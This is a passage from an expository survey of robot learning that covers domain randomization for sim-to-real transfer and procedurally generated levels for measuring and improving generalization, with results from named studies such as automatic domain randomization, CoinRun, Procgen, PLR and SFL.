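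Current projects often combine measurement with randomization. *AdaDexTrack* (2026) first measures the stiffness and damping of a robot arm and hand by moving each joint back and forth. It then randomizes the dynamics, with larger ranges for the objects than for the robot. *Ego2Real* (2026), on two-handed manipulation, varies command delays and joint offsets to cover the errors that remain after measurement.

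The width of each range depends on what engineers can know in advance. For a humanoid, *M3imic* (2026) varies the body's mass by only about a kilogram but ground friction from 0.1 to 1.6, since the robot might walk on almost any floor. When engineers also know which object the robot will handle, the ranges can be very narrow. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), a robot hand practices inserting a peg that weighs between 30 and 40 grams.

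Humanoid training still uses randomization, which now takes much less computation. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) relies on it heavily for policies meant for real robots. Training one policy to imitate 40 recorded motions takes about 50 minutes on a single graphics card.

### Recent results on humanoids and hands

In *AdaptManip* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid lifts and delivers boxes using a policy that had no extra tuning on the real robot. Training varied the box's mass, size, balance and friction against the table, as well as properties of the robot.

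Success rates for robot hands are still modest on difficult tasks. *HANDFUL* (2026) tested a policy, trained mainly in simulation, on tasks in which a hand holds one object while doing something else. The policy succeeded in 10 of 15 trials when it had to push a second object, but in only 4 of 15 when it had to pick one up. Most failures came in the second half of the task, so these rates reflect the difficulty of the sequence as well as the reality gap.

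*DexSim2Real* (2026) compares success rates in simulation and on the real hand. Across six tasks, the difference averaged 28.5 percentage points with ordinary randomization and 8.3 points when a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, guided the choice of randomization ranges. A small difference doesn't necessarily mean a high success rate, because a policy can do badly in both simulation and reality.

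### One robot is one variant

When a frozen policy works on a real robot, the robot was close enough to the training range for the policy to cope. This is weak evidence that the policy would still cope if the physics later changed. Repeated trials usually vary the starting position, while the motors, masses and floor stay much the same, so the 28 trials on the real arm all tested nearly the same physics. In both the puck and block experiments, mass and friction also stayed fixed throughout each training episode, so the policies never practiced with an object that became heavier or more slippery partway through.

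Peng and colleagues tested one deliberate change, attaching a packet of chips to the underside of the puck, which made it slide more easily and altered its contact with the table. The success rate was 91%, about the same as before. They had varied friction in training but had not simulated anything like a bag of loose chips.

Robots also change without anyone intending it. *Towards bridging the gap* notes that temperature and aging shift the values it measures, and Andrychowicz and colleagues found that repairs often altered their robot hand. A policy that fits a new robot may therefore fit it less well a year later.

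A better test of readiness is to change the robot or its terrain until the policy fails. Xie, Da and colleagues loaded the Laikago with bricks, delayed its commands and sent it up slopes. For trotting, the simulator predicted most of the limits well, although the robot climbed 11-degree slopes in simulation and only 4-degree slopes in reality. For pacing, it predicted only the delay limit well. The pacing robot carried 20 extra kilograms in simulation but 8 in reality, and climbed 13-degree slopes in simulation but 4-degree slopes in reality. A safety margin measured only in simulation can therefore be much larger than the real one.

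In *FADA*, Xie, Sobanbabu and colleagues (2026) trained humanoid robots with domain randomization and a network that used the last 0.6 seconds of sensor readings. The robots failed all five trials of walking along a line on a ramp and all five of pulling a 6-kilogram laundry basket. A policy with a different structure succeeded once on each task. The researchers then collected two minutes of data under the new conditions and retrained the part of this second policy that turns intended movements into motor commands. The updated policy succeeded in four trials on the ramp and all five with the basket. On three other tasks, its tracking error was about 16% lower than that of the first network.

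Dai and colleagues tested a 19-kilogram two-legged robot trained with loads of up to 3 kilograms and friction coefficients down to 0.4. It failed all five trials with a 15-kilogram load and all five on an oiled surface. After about 30 minutes of data collection in each condition and further training in a learned model of the new dynamics, it succeeded in four trials with the load and all five on oil.

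Both changes involved quantities that the designers had varied, so the obvious remedy was a wider range. In simulation, the researchers trained another policy with loads of up to 20 kilograms and friction coefficients down to 0.05. Under this policy, the robot crouched deeply and walked on its knees, which the researchers counted as failure in every test. A policy trained on the same wide range, but designed to infer the physics from the robot's recent movements, completed 70% of the walking segments with the load and 95% on the slippery floor.

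## How wide should the randomization be, and what does width cost?

Dai and colleagues tested a two-legged robot that failed under a heavy load when its training range was too narrow to include the load, and walked on its knees when the range was wide enough to include it. Most engineers look for a width between these extremes by trial and error, and *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes the choice as still largely empirical.

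### Too narrow, too wide

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of randomization ranges for a walking humanoid. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 meters per second with the narrow set, 0.20 with the middle set and 0.27 with the wide set. The errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed. The researchers had adjusted the middle set to balance robustness against accuracy, so it had an advantage in this comparison.

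A wide range can include worlds where no policy could succeed. Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, used such ranges on purpose. For a simulated one-legged hopper, they allowed torso sizes from −0.1 to 0.2, although a negative size makes no physical sense. Their program, LSDR, gradually moved training toward variants in which the current policy earned high returns, with a penalty to keep training from settling on a few easy ones. It ended up with sizes between about 0.0015 and 0.09, close to the range in which ordinary training could find a working policy.

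Wider ranges also give the agent less practice on the most likely variants. As *Physical AI* points out, a range that contains the true value helps little if the distribution puts almost no probability near that value. The problem grows quickly with the number of parameters. If the program draws values evenly and independently, doubling the width of one range halves the share of episodes near any given value. Doubling the widths of ten ranges cuts the share near any given combination of values by a factor of 1,024.

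A third difficulty is that implausible combinations of parameters can teach a policy to ignore the wrong things, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). Suppose the simulator randomizes a floor's appearance and friction independently. A policy with a camera then learns that shiny floors are no more slippery than others, so it doesn't slow down on a real floor that is shiny because it's wet.

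### Widening the range as the policy improves

OpenAI automated the choice of ranges for the robot hand that had earlier turned a block. The method, automatic domain randomization, comes from Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. Training starts in a single simulated world, calibrated with measurements from the real hand. Every parameter therefore begins with a range of zero width, and the program moves the lower and upper boundaries of each range separately:

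1. It picks a parameter at random, and one of that parameter's two boundaries.
2. It runs an episode with the parameter fixed at this boundary and all the others drawn from their current ranges, then records the number of successes.
3. Once it has 240 results for the boundary, it averages them.
4. If the average is at least 20 successes, it moves the boundary outward by 0.02. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the boundary inward by 0.02. Otherwise the boundary stays where it is. The program then discards the 240 results and starts collecting new ones.

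In the block task, each target orientation the policy reaches counts as one success, up to 50 per episode. About half of all episodes are boundary tests. The rest draw every parameter from its current range, and the policy learns from both kinds.

The step of 0.02 is in rescaled units. The block's sliding friction, for example, is its calibrated value times e^λ, where λ is the number the program varies, so one step changes friction by about 2%. Block size is the calibrated value times e^(0.15λ), so one step changes it by only 0.3%.

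Here is how a run might begin, with invented averages for two parameters:

| Boundary tested | Average successes | Range of λ afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Friction, upper | 26 | 0 to 0.02 |
| Friction, lower | 23 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| Size, upper | 15 | 0 to 0 |
| Friction, upper | 21 | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| Friction, lower | 8 | 0 to 0.04 |

After these 1,200 boundary tests, the agent trains with friction between the calibrated value and 4% above it, and the block's size is still fixed. OpenAI capped each boundary at 4, and reaching that cap takes at least 200 outward moves, or 48,000 test episodes.

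To track the overall width, Akkaya and colleagues use the entropy of the training distribution, averaged over its d parameters:

H = (1/d) · Σ log(upper boundary − lower boundary)

The logarithm is natural, so e^H is the geometric mean of the widths. For two parameters with ranges of width 1 and 0.25, H = (0 − 1.386)/2 = −0.693, and e^H is 0.5. If one distribution's entropy is 0.7 higher than another's, its ranges are typically about twice as wide.

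### What the wider ranges achieved

Akkaya and colleagues ran ten trials of each policy on the real hand. The widths below come from their entropies and are relative to the manual ranges. The simulation scores come from a test set with manually chosen ranges much like those used in 2018.

| Policy | Training time | Relative width | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
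| Manual ranges | 13.8 days | 1 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 0.6 days | 0.6 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 4.4 days | 1.2 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 13.8 days | 1.6 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, XL | longer, with more computing power | 1.9 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, XXL | longer, with more computing power | 2.1 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The ratios may understate the difference, because the entropy for the manual ranges is an upper bound. The researchers obtained it by running the widening procedure on the finished policy, without further training, until the ranges stopped changing.

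At equal training time, widening the randomization ranges automatically instead of setting them manually raised the mean score on the real hand from 2.7 to 13.3. The simulation scores did not predict this improvement, since the policy with manual ranges scored slightly higher in simulation. Even the best policy was inconsistent on the real hand. It reached the maximum of 50 in four trials but stopped at 13 or fewer in four others.

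The table doesn't isolate the effect of width, because the small, medium and large policies are snapshots of a single training run and the wider ones had trained for longer. The manual ranges were also at a disadvantage. OpenAI had chosen them for its 2018 setup, where adjusting them took months, and didn't adjust them again when the hardware changed. The comparison is therefore good evidence that automatic widening saves manual work, but weaker evidence that it beats ranges an expert has just tuned.

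The researchers also put the original 2018 policy back on the hand, and its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0. Between the two tests, they had extended the rubber on the fingertips, moved cables inside the fingers, enlarged a pulley in the wrist and revised the simulator. They presume that these changes caused the drop. Even with randomized training, the policy apparently lost almost four-fifths of its performance to modest repairs and upgrades.

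Gradual widening also helped. When Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch with the ranges fixed at the small, medium, large or XL level, each wider setting took longer to learn. The run that started from zero width and widened gradually learned faster than all of them. Akkaya and colleagues suspect that with wide enough ranges, a policy trained from scratch would never succeed often enough to learn anything.

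For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the moves, and the policy only had to carry them out by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube. In each of ten trials, the hand tried to apply the same scramble to a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a cube scrambled that way. The scramble takes 26 turns and 17 flips. The best policy completed at least half of it in 60% of trials and all of it in 20%, using a cube with built-in sensors that reported how far each face had turned. With cameras alone, these rates fell to 20% and 0%. A policy trained with the manual ranges never reached the halfway point.

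The best cube policy averaged 26.8 completed moves and the second best 17.8, although their randomization ranges differed in width by only about 1%. Extra training or luck must account for most of that gap. Training for the cube took several months and about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

Akkaya and colleagues added a second network that interfered with the hand's commands and pushed on the object, to imitate effects missing from the simulator. They gave this network new random weights in every episode and let the widening procedure set how strongly it interfered. In simulated transfer tests, training with these random networks worked better than training against an opponent that learned to make the policy fail. The researchers attributed this to variety helping more than a strong opponent. They also expected such variety to teach a network with memory to adapt during an episode,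 and tested this with sudden perturbations.

### Other ways to choose the ranges

Automatic domain randomization learns about only one boundary from each test. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, adjust all parameters at once with a method called DORAEMON. It looks for the most varied training distribution in which the policy still succeeds often enough:

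maximize the entropy of p(ξ), subject to: probability of success ≥ α

Each update can change the distribution only slightly. To predict the success rate after an update, the program reuses the latest training episodes and gives more weight to variants that would become more common. If success falls below α, it looks for a nearby distribution in which the policy does better.

For example, a motorized cart might have to hold its position on a slope whose angle varies between episodes. If the motor can push with a force of half the cart's weight, the cart can hold still on slopes of up to 30 degrees. With α at 50%, the program keeps adding steeper slopes until the cart fails in half of all episodes, which means that much of the training takes place on impossible slopes. Tiboni and colleagues accept this because a stricter limit can leave out difficult but solvable variants. They used 50% in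 all their experiments.

A real robot arm had to push a box with a hidden, off-center mass to within 3 centimeters of a target. Training could vary 17 parameters. In 30 trials per method, DORAEMON succeeded 60% of the time, LSDR 47%, automatic domain randomization 27% and training without randomization 13%. The difference between DORAEMON and LSDR is only four trials and could be chance. Policies trained on the full ranges from the start never succeeded, so too much randomization was worse than none in this test. These policies had also failed almost every time in simulation, which means they hadn't learned the task in the first place.

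These methods set the ranges without data from the real robot. If engineers can run the robot, they can fit the ranges to it. SimOpt, from *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), trains a policy in simulation, then runs it on the robot and in many simulated variants. It shifts the training distribution toward the variants whose motion was closest to the real recording, then repeats the process with a new policy. BayesSim, which Mozifian and colleagues mention as related, instead uses real recordings to estimate how probable each simulator setting is. DROPO fits the training distribution to existing recordings, much like the method Fickinger and colleagues analyzed, and resets the simulator to each recorded state as it does so.

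*Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues, 2023) compared SimOpt, DROPO and two other methods on four simulated robots, using a second simulation in place of reality. Each method had at most five recordings of 200 steps, about ten seconds in total. When the two simulations differed only in the values being fitted, SimOpt solved all four tasks within five rounds, and DROPO needed only one recording. SimOpt did worse on the humanoid when the data were noisy or some other parameters were set wrongly, because a bad policy in one round produced poor data for the next. DROPO had the best results overall, though some of its developers ran the benchmark. It also requires the robot's complete state at every step, which real sensors may not provide.

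Another method, DROID, narrowed its randomization ranges almost to zero. This left a single best guess about the robot, so the policy trained with almost no variety.

A language model can also propose ranges. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) first had GPT-4 write the reward function and trained an initial policy without randomization. They then changed one simulator parameter at a time to find the lowest and highest values at which this policy still worked. They gave GPT-4 these limits and had it choose which parameters to vary and how widely. For bounciness, GPT-4 chose the lower half of the tested range, on the grounds that the task wasn't about bouncing.

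The test used a real four-legged robot that was supposed to walk at 2 meters per second along a five-meter track. All the policies below used the same reward function.

| Ranges used in training | Average speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|
| No randomization | 1.21 |
| Chosen by human engineers | 1.35 |
| Full width of the tested limits | 1.43 |
| Drawn at random within the tested limits | 0.98 |
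| Chosen by GPT-4 within the tested limits | 1.66 |
| Chosen by GPT-4 without the tested limits | 0.09 |

The GPT-4 figures are averages over 16 proposals. The best proposal reached 1.83 meters per second, but Ma and colleagues could identify it only by trying all 16 on the robot. Without the tested limits, 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily and dangerously that they counted as failures, so GPT-4's proposals depended on the simulated tests. Policies trained on the full width used more force than necessary, which the researchers attribute mainly to a friction range of 0 to 10. Speeds also varied a lot between trials, and the difference between the human and full-width ranges is too small to support a conclusion.

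Researchers are still refining gradual widening. *HORIZON* (2026) expands the physical ranges in stages and saves the policy before each one. If an expansion fails, the program restores the saved policy and tries a finer boundary.

### Measuring the price

Even a narrow range can be worth its drawbacks. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) used *GzDRL*, a system for training robots in the Gazebo simulator, to train two policies for a simulated drone balancing a pendulum. One policy trained with fixed physics, while the other trained with mass, inertia and motor response times that varied by up to 10% in either direction and changed every ten episodes.

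| Training | Return during training | Return on 1,000 randomized test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed physics | 428 | 440 |
| Randomized physics | 398 | 643 |

Haridevan and colleagues say the randomized agent learned more conservatively. Its return during training was 7% lower, a difference well within the spread between episodes (a standard deviation of more than 130), but it scored 46% higher on the randomized tests. The 7% doesn't cleanly measure how much randomization lowers performance on an unchanged drone, because the two policies trained under different physics. The benefit is clearer, but it applies to changes of the size the policy trained on.

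Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested more widths and three learning methods in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*. PPO, a common choice in robotics, learns only from fresh experience. SAC also reuses old experience, and TD-MPC2 learns a model of the world and plans with it. They trained agents with each method on simulated control tasks, both without randomization and at four widths. The range for mass, for example, was 85–115% of normal at the narrowest width and 50–180% at the widest. They then tested the agents on 15 variants close to normal and 15 further away, with masses 15–30% above or below normal.

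None of the three methods had a consistent advantage under randomization, and wider ranges didn't consistently help. On variants close to normal, the narrowest randomization often did better than training with fixed physics, but widening the range could undo the gain. On more distant variants, the two widest settings didn't reliably beat the narrower ones, although only they covered all of the test conditions. In a task where a finger spins an object, the narrowest setting did well even on variants outside its range. Covering the test conditions therefore didn't guarantee good performance and wasn't always necessary for it. These results come from each method's best training run, so they don't measure how often a wide range makes training fail.

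The widest setting can disappoint, perhaps because the policy gets very little practice on the robot it will most probably control, one with close to normal properties. This setting varies mass, damping, motor strength, friction and length. If the program draws each value evenly and independently, only about one training variant in 600 has all five values close to normal, compared with about one in 40 at the next width down.

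*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* concludes that the caution learned from randomized training is worthwhile when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise wastes performance. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* also favors measuring what can be measured first and randomizing the rest, and recommends testing the policy both on the normal robot and on settings left out of training. This works well for deploying a policy on a particular robot. If the robot also has to cope with later changes, engineers can't set the width from today's measurements. They have to estimate how much its load, floor and motors might change during its working life, and accept some loss of performance until those changes occur.

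## How many levels must an agent see, and does it matter which?

Engineers can vary friction or mass by giving each a range of values and widening it step by step. The layout of a maze or video game level can't be varied this way because it isn't a single number, so designers write a level generator, a program that builds a layout from a random seed (a whole number that fixes all of the program's random choices). This method, called procedural generation, can supply billions of different levels, which lets researchers measure how many an agent must train on before it can handle a new one.

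### Learning levels by heart

For years, researchers usually tested game-playing agents on the same levels the agents had trained on, so the tests couldn't distinguish skill from memory. With a level generator, they can train an agent on levels from one set of seeds and test it on levels from another. The difference between its performance on the two sets is the generalization gap. An agent with a large gap has overfitted, meaning it relies on details of its training levels.

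*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduces CoinRun, a simple platform game built to measure this gap. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end without touching any obstacle. The coin is the only source of reward. The researchers trained nine agents for 256 million steps each, eight on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and one on an unbounded supply. They did this with a small network of three convolutional layers (which scan an image for local patterns) and with a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. The table shows success rates averaged over five repetitions.

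| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 2,000 | 92.7% | 75.6% | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 84.0% | 98.1% | 97.3% |
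| 12,000 | 89.1% | 86.4% | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unbounded | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

With 100 levels, both agents almost always succeeded in training and failed on a third of new levels. The agent with an unlimited supply of levels saw about 2 million, one per episode. If episodes are of similar length, an agent limited to 100 levels plays each one about 20,000 times, which is enough to memorize them.

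The small network overfitted heavily with fewer than 4,000 levels, and its gap was still 1.7 percentage points at 16,000. The deeper network's gap was that small at 4,000. After training on 2,000 levels, the deeper network did about as well on new levels as the small network did with an unbounded supply. So even within one simple game, the number of levels an agent needs depends on its network.

How many levels an agent needs also depends on how it trains. With only 500 levels, the deeper network did better on new ones when the researchers penalized large weights or covered parts of the image with randomly colored rectangles, a relative of domain randomization. Making the actions more random helped most, perhaps because the agent reached states it would otherwise have missed, as in the Laikago's training.

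More demanding tasks need more levels. In another of the team's games, the agent has to find its way through a maze while seeing only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it, so it has to remember where it has been. An agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of them and 87.5% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 training mazes. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the agent's type of memory network generalizes poorly.

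In a third game, with several coins scattered over platforms, more variety eventually improved performance even on the training levels. The average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, as memorizing became harder, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. The researchers attribute the rise to the many easy levels in a large set, where the agent learns skills it can use on hard ones.

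In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment on the 16 games of Procgen, the benchmark later used to test LEEP. They trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, the agents overfitted strongly to small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on unseen ones.

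In a side experiment, the agents played the levels in a fixed order and moved on only after completing each one, much as in older Atari benchmarks. In most games they became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers then shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

A public competition shows how much better methods can get out of few levels. Entrants had 8 million training steps per game and up to two hours on one graphics processor. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, report average scores over 20 games, on a scale where 1 is roughly the maximum:

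| Entry | 200 training levels | Unlimited training levels |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers' baseline | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Winner | 0.61 | 0.77 |

The winner did better with 200 levels than the baseline did with an unlimited supply. But restricting the number of levels lowered every entry's score and changed the ranking. The entry that came second with unlimited levels came eighth with 200.

### When the test levels come from another generator

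In CoinRun and Procgen, the training and test levels come from the same generator, so these experiments measure interpolation. The coin in CoinRun is always at the right end of the level, so an agent that has learned to run right instead of looking for the coin would still pass. Later researchers moved the coin to check whether agents had learned this. To test whether agents can handle other kinds of level, researchers need levels from a different source.

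In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) wrote level generators for four simple arcade games and trained agents on their output. They then tested the agents on new generated levels and on five human-made levels per game. The table gives scores as a share of the maximum, using the better of two training methods for each game.

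| Game | Hard generated levels | Human-made levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 63% | 62% |
| Zelda | 66% | 29% |
| Boulderdash | 28% | 14% |
| Frogs | 57% | 0% |

The agent for Solarfox, in which a ship collects gems, did equally well on generated and human-made levels, although this result is based on a single training run. In Frogs, where a frog crosses roads and rivers, the agent won more than half of the hard generated levels and none of the human-made ones. Justesen and colleagues conclude that transfer depends heavily on how closely the generator's levels resemble the human-made ones. Generating more levels with the same program can't correct this mismatch.

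Training on human-made levels alone didn't solve the problem either, because there were too few of them. An agent trained on one Zelda level scored 7.0 out of 8 on that level but often did worse than random play on the others.

Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, made a more systematic comparison for a wheeled robot that navigates by laser scanner. They used four map generators. One scatters obstacles over open ground, one builds mazes, and one builds networks of passages that meet at odd angles. The fourth assembles tiles under rules about which can be neighbors, and it produces warehouses, caverns, labyrinths or obstacle fields depending on its settings. The researchers trained one policy on each generator and a fifth on all four, then tested every policy in simulation on 1,000 maps of each kind. The success rates are averages over three training runs.

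| Trained on | Open ground | Mazes | Passages | Tiles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Mazes | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% | 66.8% |
| Passages | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Tiles | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.1% |
| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

The policy trained on open ground got new maps every million steps, but it had never needed to go around a long wall. In mazes, it drove straight toward the goal and crashed 97% of the time. The maze policy transferred much better, succeeding on 85% of open maps. Its failures there included overshooting the goal and circling it until time ran out.

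The policy trained on all four generators came within half a percentage point of each specialist, or beat it, with only about a quarter as much practice on each kind of map. By contrast, robots in the previous section lost performance when their randomization ranges were too wide. A likely reason for the difference is that a robot can't see mass or friction directly, but this one can see walls with its scanner, so one policy can drive differently in a maze and on open ground.

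The combined policy's tests were still interpolation, because it had trained on all four generators. The specialists' results on the three generators they hadn't trained on are better evidence of how a policy handles an unfamiliar kind of map. There, the policy trained on tiles averaged 84% and the one trained on open ground averaged 34%. The tile generator probably prepared the robot best because it produces the widest variety of layouts.

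Training on more varied maps did not make up for a lack of memory or route planning. Mazes remained the hardest kind of map for the combined policy, which timed out in 19% of them. In a second experiment, the researchers trained new policies on all four generators with a slightly different reward. The policy without memory solved 70% of mazes, the one with memory solved 81%, and one that received directions from a separate route planner solved 99%.

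Jestel and colleagues saw the same weakness on a real robot in a maze-like course. The combined policy drove into a dead end, came out, went back in and never reached the goal. A policy with memory entered that dead end once, briefly explored another and then reached the goal. These were individual runs, so they illustrate the difference but don't give a success rate.

### Choosing levels by regret

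Many generated levels teach an agent little because they are too easy, too hard or impossible. An obvious remedy is to match the levels to the agent's ability. Justesen and colleagues tried a simple version, raising a difficulty setting by 0.01 after each win and lowering it by 0.01 after each loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Frogs, an agent trained only at full difficulty learned nothing, while one trained with this rule won 57% of hard levels. In Boulderdash, the agent trained with this rule began to lose at a difficulty of about 0.2, so it never practiced on hard levels and did worse on them than an agent trained on them from the start.

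More general methods need no difficulty setting. They belong to a field called unsupervised environment design, in which a "teacher" program chooses the levels and the agent learns to play them. The teacher can't just choose the levels where the agent does worst, because it would then choose impossible ones. Many methods therefore look for levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's own:

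regret(π, ξ) = J(π*_ξ, ξ) − J(π, ξ)

Here π*_ξ is the best policy for level ξ. Suppose reaching the goal of a maze earns 1 point and the agent faces three mazes:

| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher looking for the lowest return would choose the third maze, where there is nothing to learn, while one looking for the highest regret would choose the second. If training reaches a point where neither the teacher nor the agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, the agent's largest regret over all levels is as small as any policy can make it.

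This objective is closely related to the worst-case objective. In the locked-door example, an informed agent needs exactly one attempt whichever key works, so minimizing the largest regret gives the same policy as optimizing the worst case. The two objectives differ when some levels are harder than others even for the best policy.

Nobody knows the best possible return in a new level, so *PAIRED*, introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), estimates it with a second agent. One network designs a level, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, play it. The designer's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The designer gets no reward for an impossible level, because both agents fail, or for a level that both can solve. As the protagonist improves, the designer has to find harder levels that the antagonist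 can still solve. In the original experiments, agents trained this way did better in new environments than agents trained on random or worst-case levels.

Prioritized level replay (PLR) needs no designer network. As *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) describes it, the program sometimes gives the agent a new random level and sometimes one that the agent has played before. Each level has a score that estimates how much the agent could still learn from it, based on how far the agent's predictions of its own return were off. The program chooses among the old levels with probability

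P = (1 − ρ) · P_S + ρ · P_C

where P_S favors levels with high scores and P_C favors levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time, whose scores may be out of date. Suppose three levels have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and the agent last played them 1, 2 and 7 episodes ago. If both distributions are proportional to these numbers, P_S is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and P_C is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. With ρ = 0.3, the program replays the levels with probabilities of 0.45, 0.27 and 0.28.

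PLR began as a practical way to learn faster and lacked PAIRED's guarantee. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) extends the theory to a modified version in which the agent updates its weights only on replayed levels and plays new random levels only so that the program can score them. Another method, ACCEL, gradually builds harder levels by making small random changes to high-scoring ones, such as adding or removing a wall.

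*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) addressed problems in PAIRED with several changes, including a bonus that keeps the choices of the designer and both agents varied. These changes brought PAIRED's results close to those of PLR and ACCEL in car racing, mazes and simulated walking.

### How well random levels hold up

The guarantees apply to true regret, but PLR and ACCEL use only estimates of it. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested how well two common scores estimate regret in JaxNav, a simulation in which robots with laser scanners cross cluttered rooms. One score measures how much better an episode went than the agent had predicted, and the other compares the agent's predictions with its best result so far on the same level.

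Rutherford and colleagues compared both scores with a level's "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, for a level the agent solves half the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. One score had no correlation with learnability, and the other had only a weak one. The researchers suspect that the agents are bad at predicting their own returns because they see so little of the room at once.

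As a result, the programs mostly replayed levels that the agent had already mastered:

| Collection of levels | Agent's average success rate | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 69% | 0.01 |
| Kept by PLR | 84–85% | 0.01–0.02 |
| Kept by ACCEL | 94–97% | 0.01 |
| Chosen for learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

With four robots in the room, neither PLR nor ACCEL beat random sampling. The comparison slightly favored random sampling, because the researchers tuned the basic learning algorithm for it and used the same settings for every method. But they also tuned PLR and ACCEL separately, with 90 trial runs for PLR and 270 for ACCEL.

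The method in the last row, sampling for learnability (SFL), measures p directly. At regular intervals, it has the agent play thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest p(1 − p), and trains the agent on them, often mixed with new random ones. SFL did better than random sampling, PLR and ACCEL in tests with four robots, and better than random sampling and PLR on a benchmark of generated rule sets.

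With one robot, the choice of levels made little difference to average performance, and SFL's advantage showed up only on the hardest levels. The researchers tested each agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, picked out those where it did worst, and tested it again on these. EPOpt uses the same measure, conditional value at risk, to train agents. SFL did best over a wide range of cutoffs. It also did best on the hardest levels in simple grid mazes, but with half as many walls all the methods performed about equally well.

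The researchers also trained one agent using true regret, which they could calculate because they knew which levels were solvable. It did about as well as SFL. So choosing levels by regret works in this test, and the weakness is in the estimates of regret.

SFL needs tasks that end in clear success or failure and whose outcomes don't depend on chance. The agent also has to play many levels that it never trains on, which is practical in a fast simulator. Where simulation is slow, it is harder to improve on plain random sampling.

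### Generated physics tasks

CoinRun's levels are all versions of one task, whereas *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) generates levels that vary the task itself. Each level is a flat scene of circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters. The agent controls the motors and thrusters and has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. Depending on how the parts fit together, this can mean driving a car, walking, swinging up a pole or playing pinball.

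The researchers trained agents for 5 billion steps on randomly generated scenes and tested them on 74 scenes made by hand. Performance without further training depended strongly on the number of parts:

- In small scenes, the agent quickly learned to solve most of the hand-made levels.
- In medium scenes, it solved a lower share but still managed a number of levels it had never seen.
- In large scenes, it improved slowly and unevenly. The researchers think that more of the large random scenes are impossible, so the agent has less to learn from.

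All 74 scenes lie inside the training range because the generator could produce any of them, but it would almost never assemble a working walking machine by chance. A test can therefore count as interpolation even when the agent has practiced on hardly anything similar.

Matthews and colleagues used SFL to choose the training scenes. In preliminary runs, PLR and ACCEL did no better than random sampling, which matches the JaxNav results.

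Broad training also helped the agents learn new tasks faster. In one hand-made scene, a car has to jump a gap, which requires first backing away from the goal to build up speed. An agent trained only on this scene didn't succeed once in a billion steps. The agent trained on random scenes had never seen this one but succeeded about 5% of the time. Those few successes gave it something to learn from, and after a little further training it solved the scene reliably. Broad training turned failure into success like this in only 2 of the 74 scenes, but further training of the general agent usually worked better than starting from scratch.

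### Imagined levels and written games

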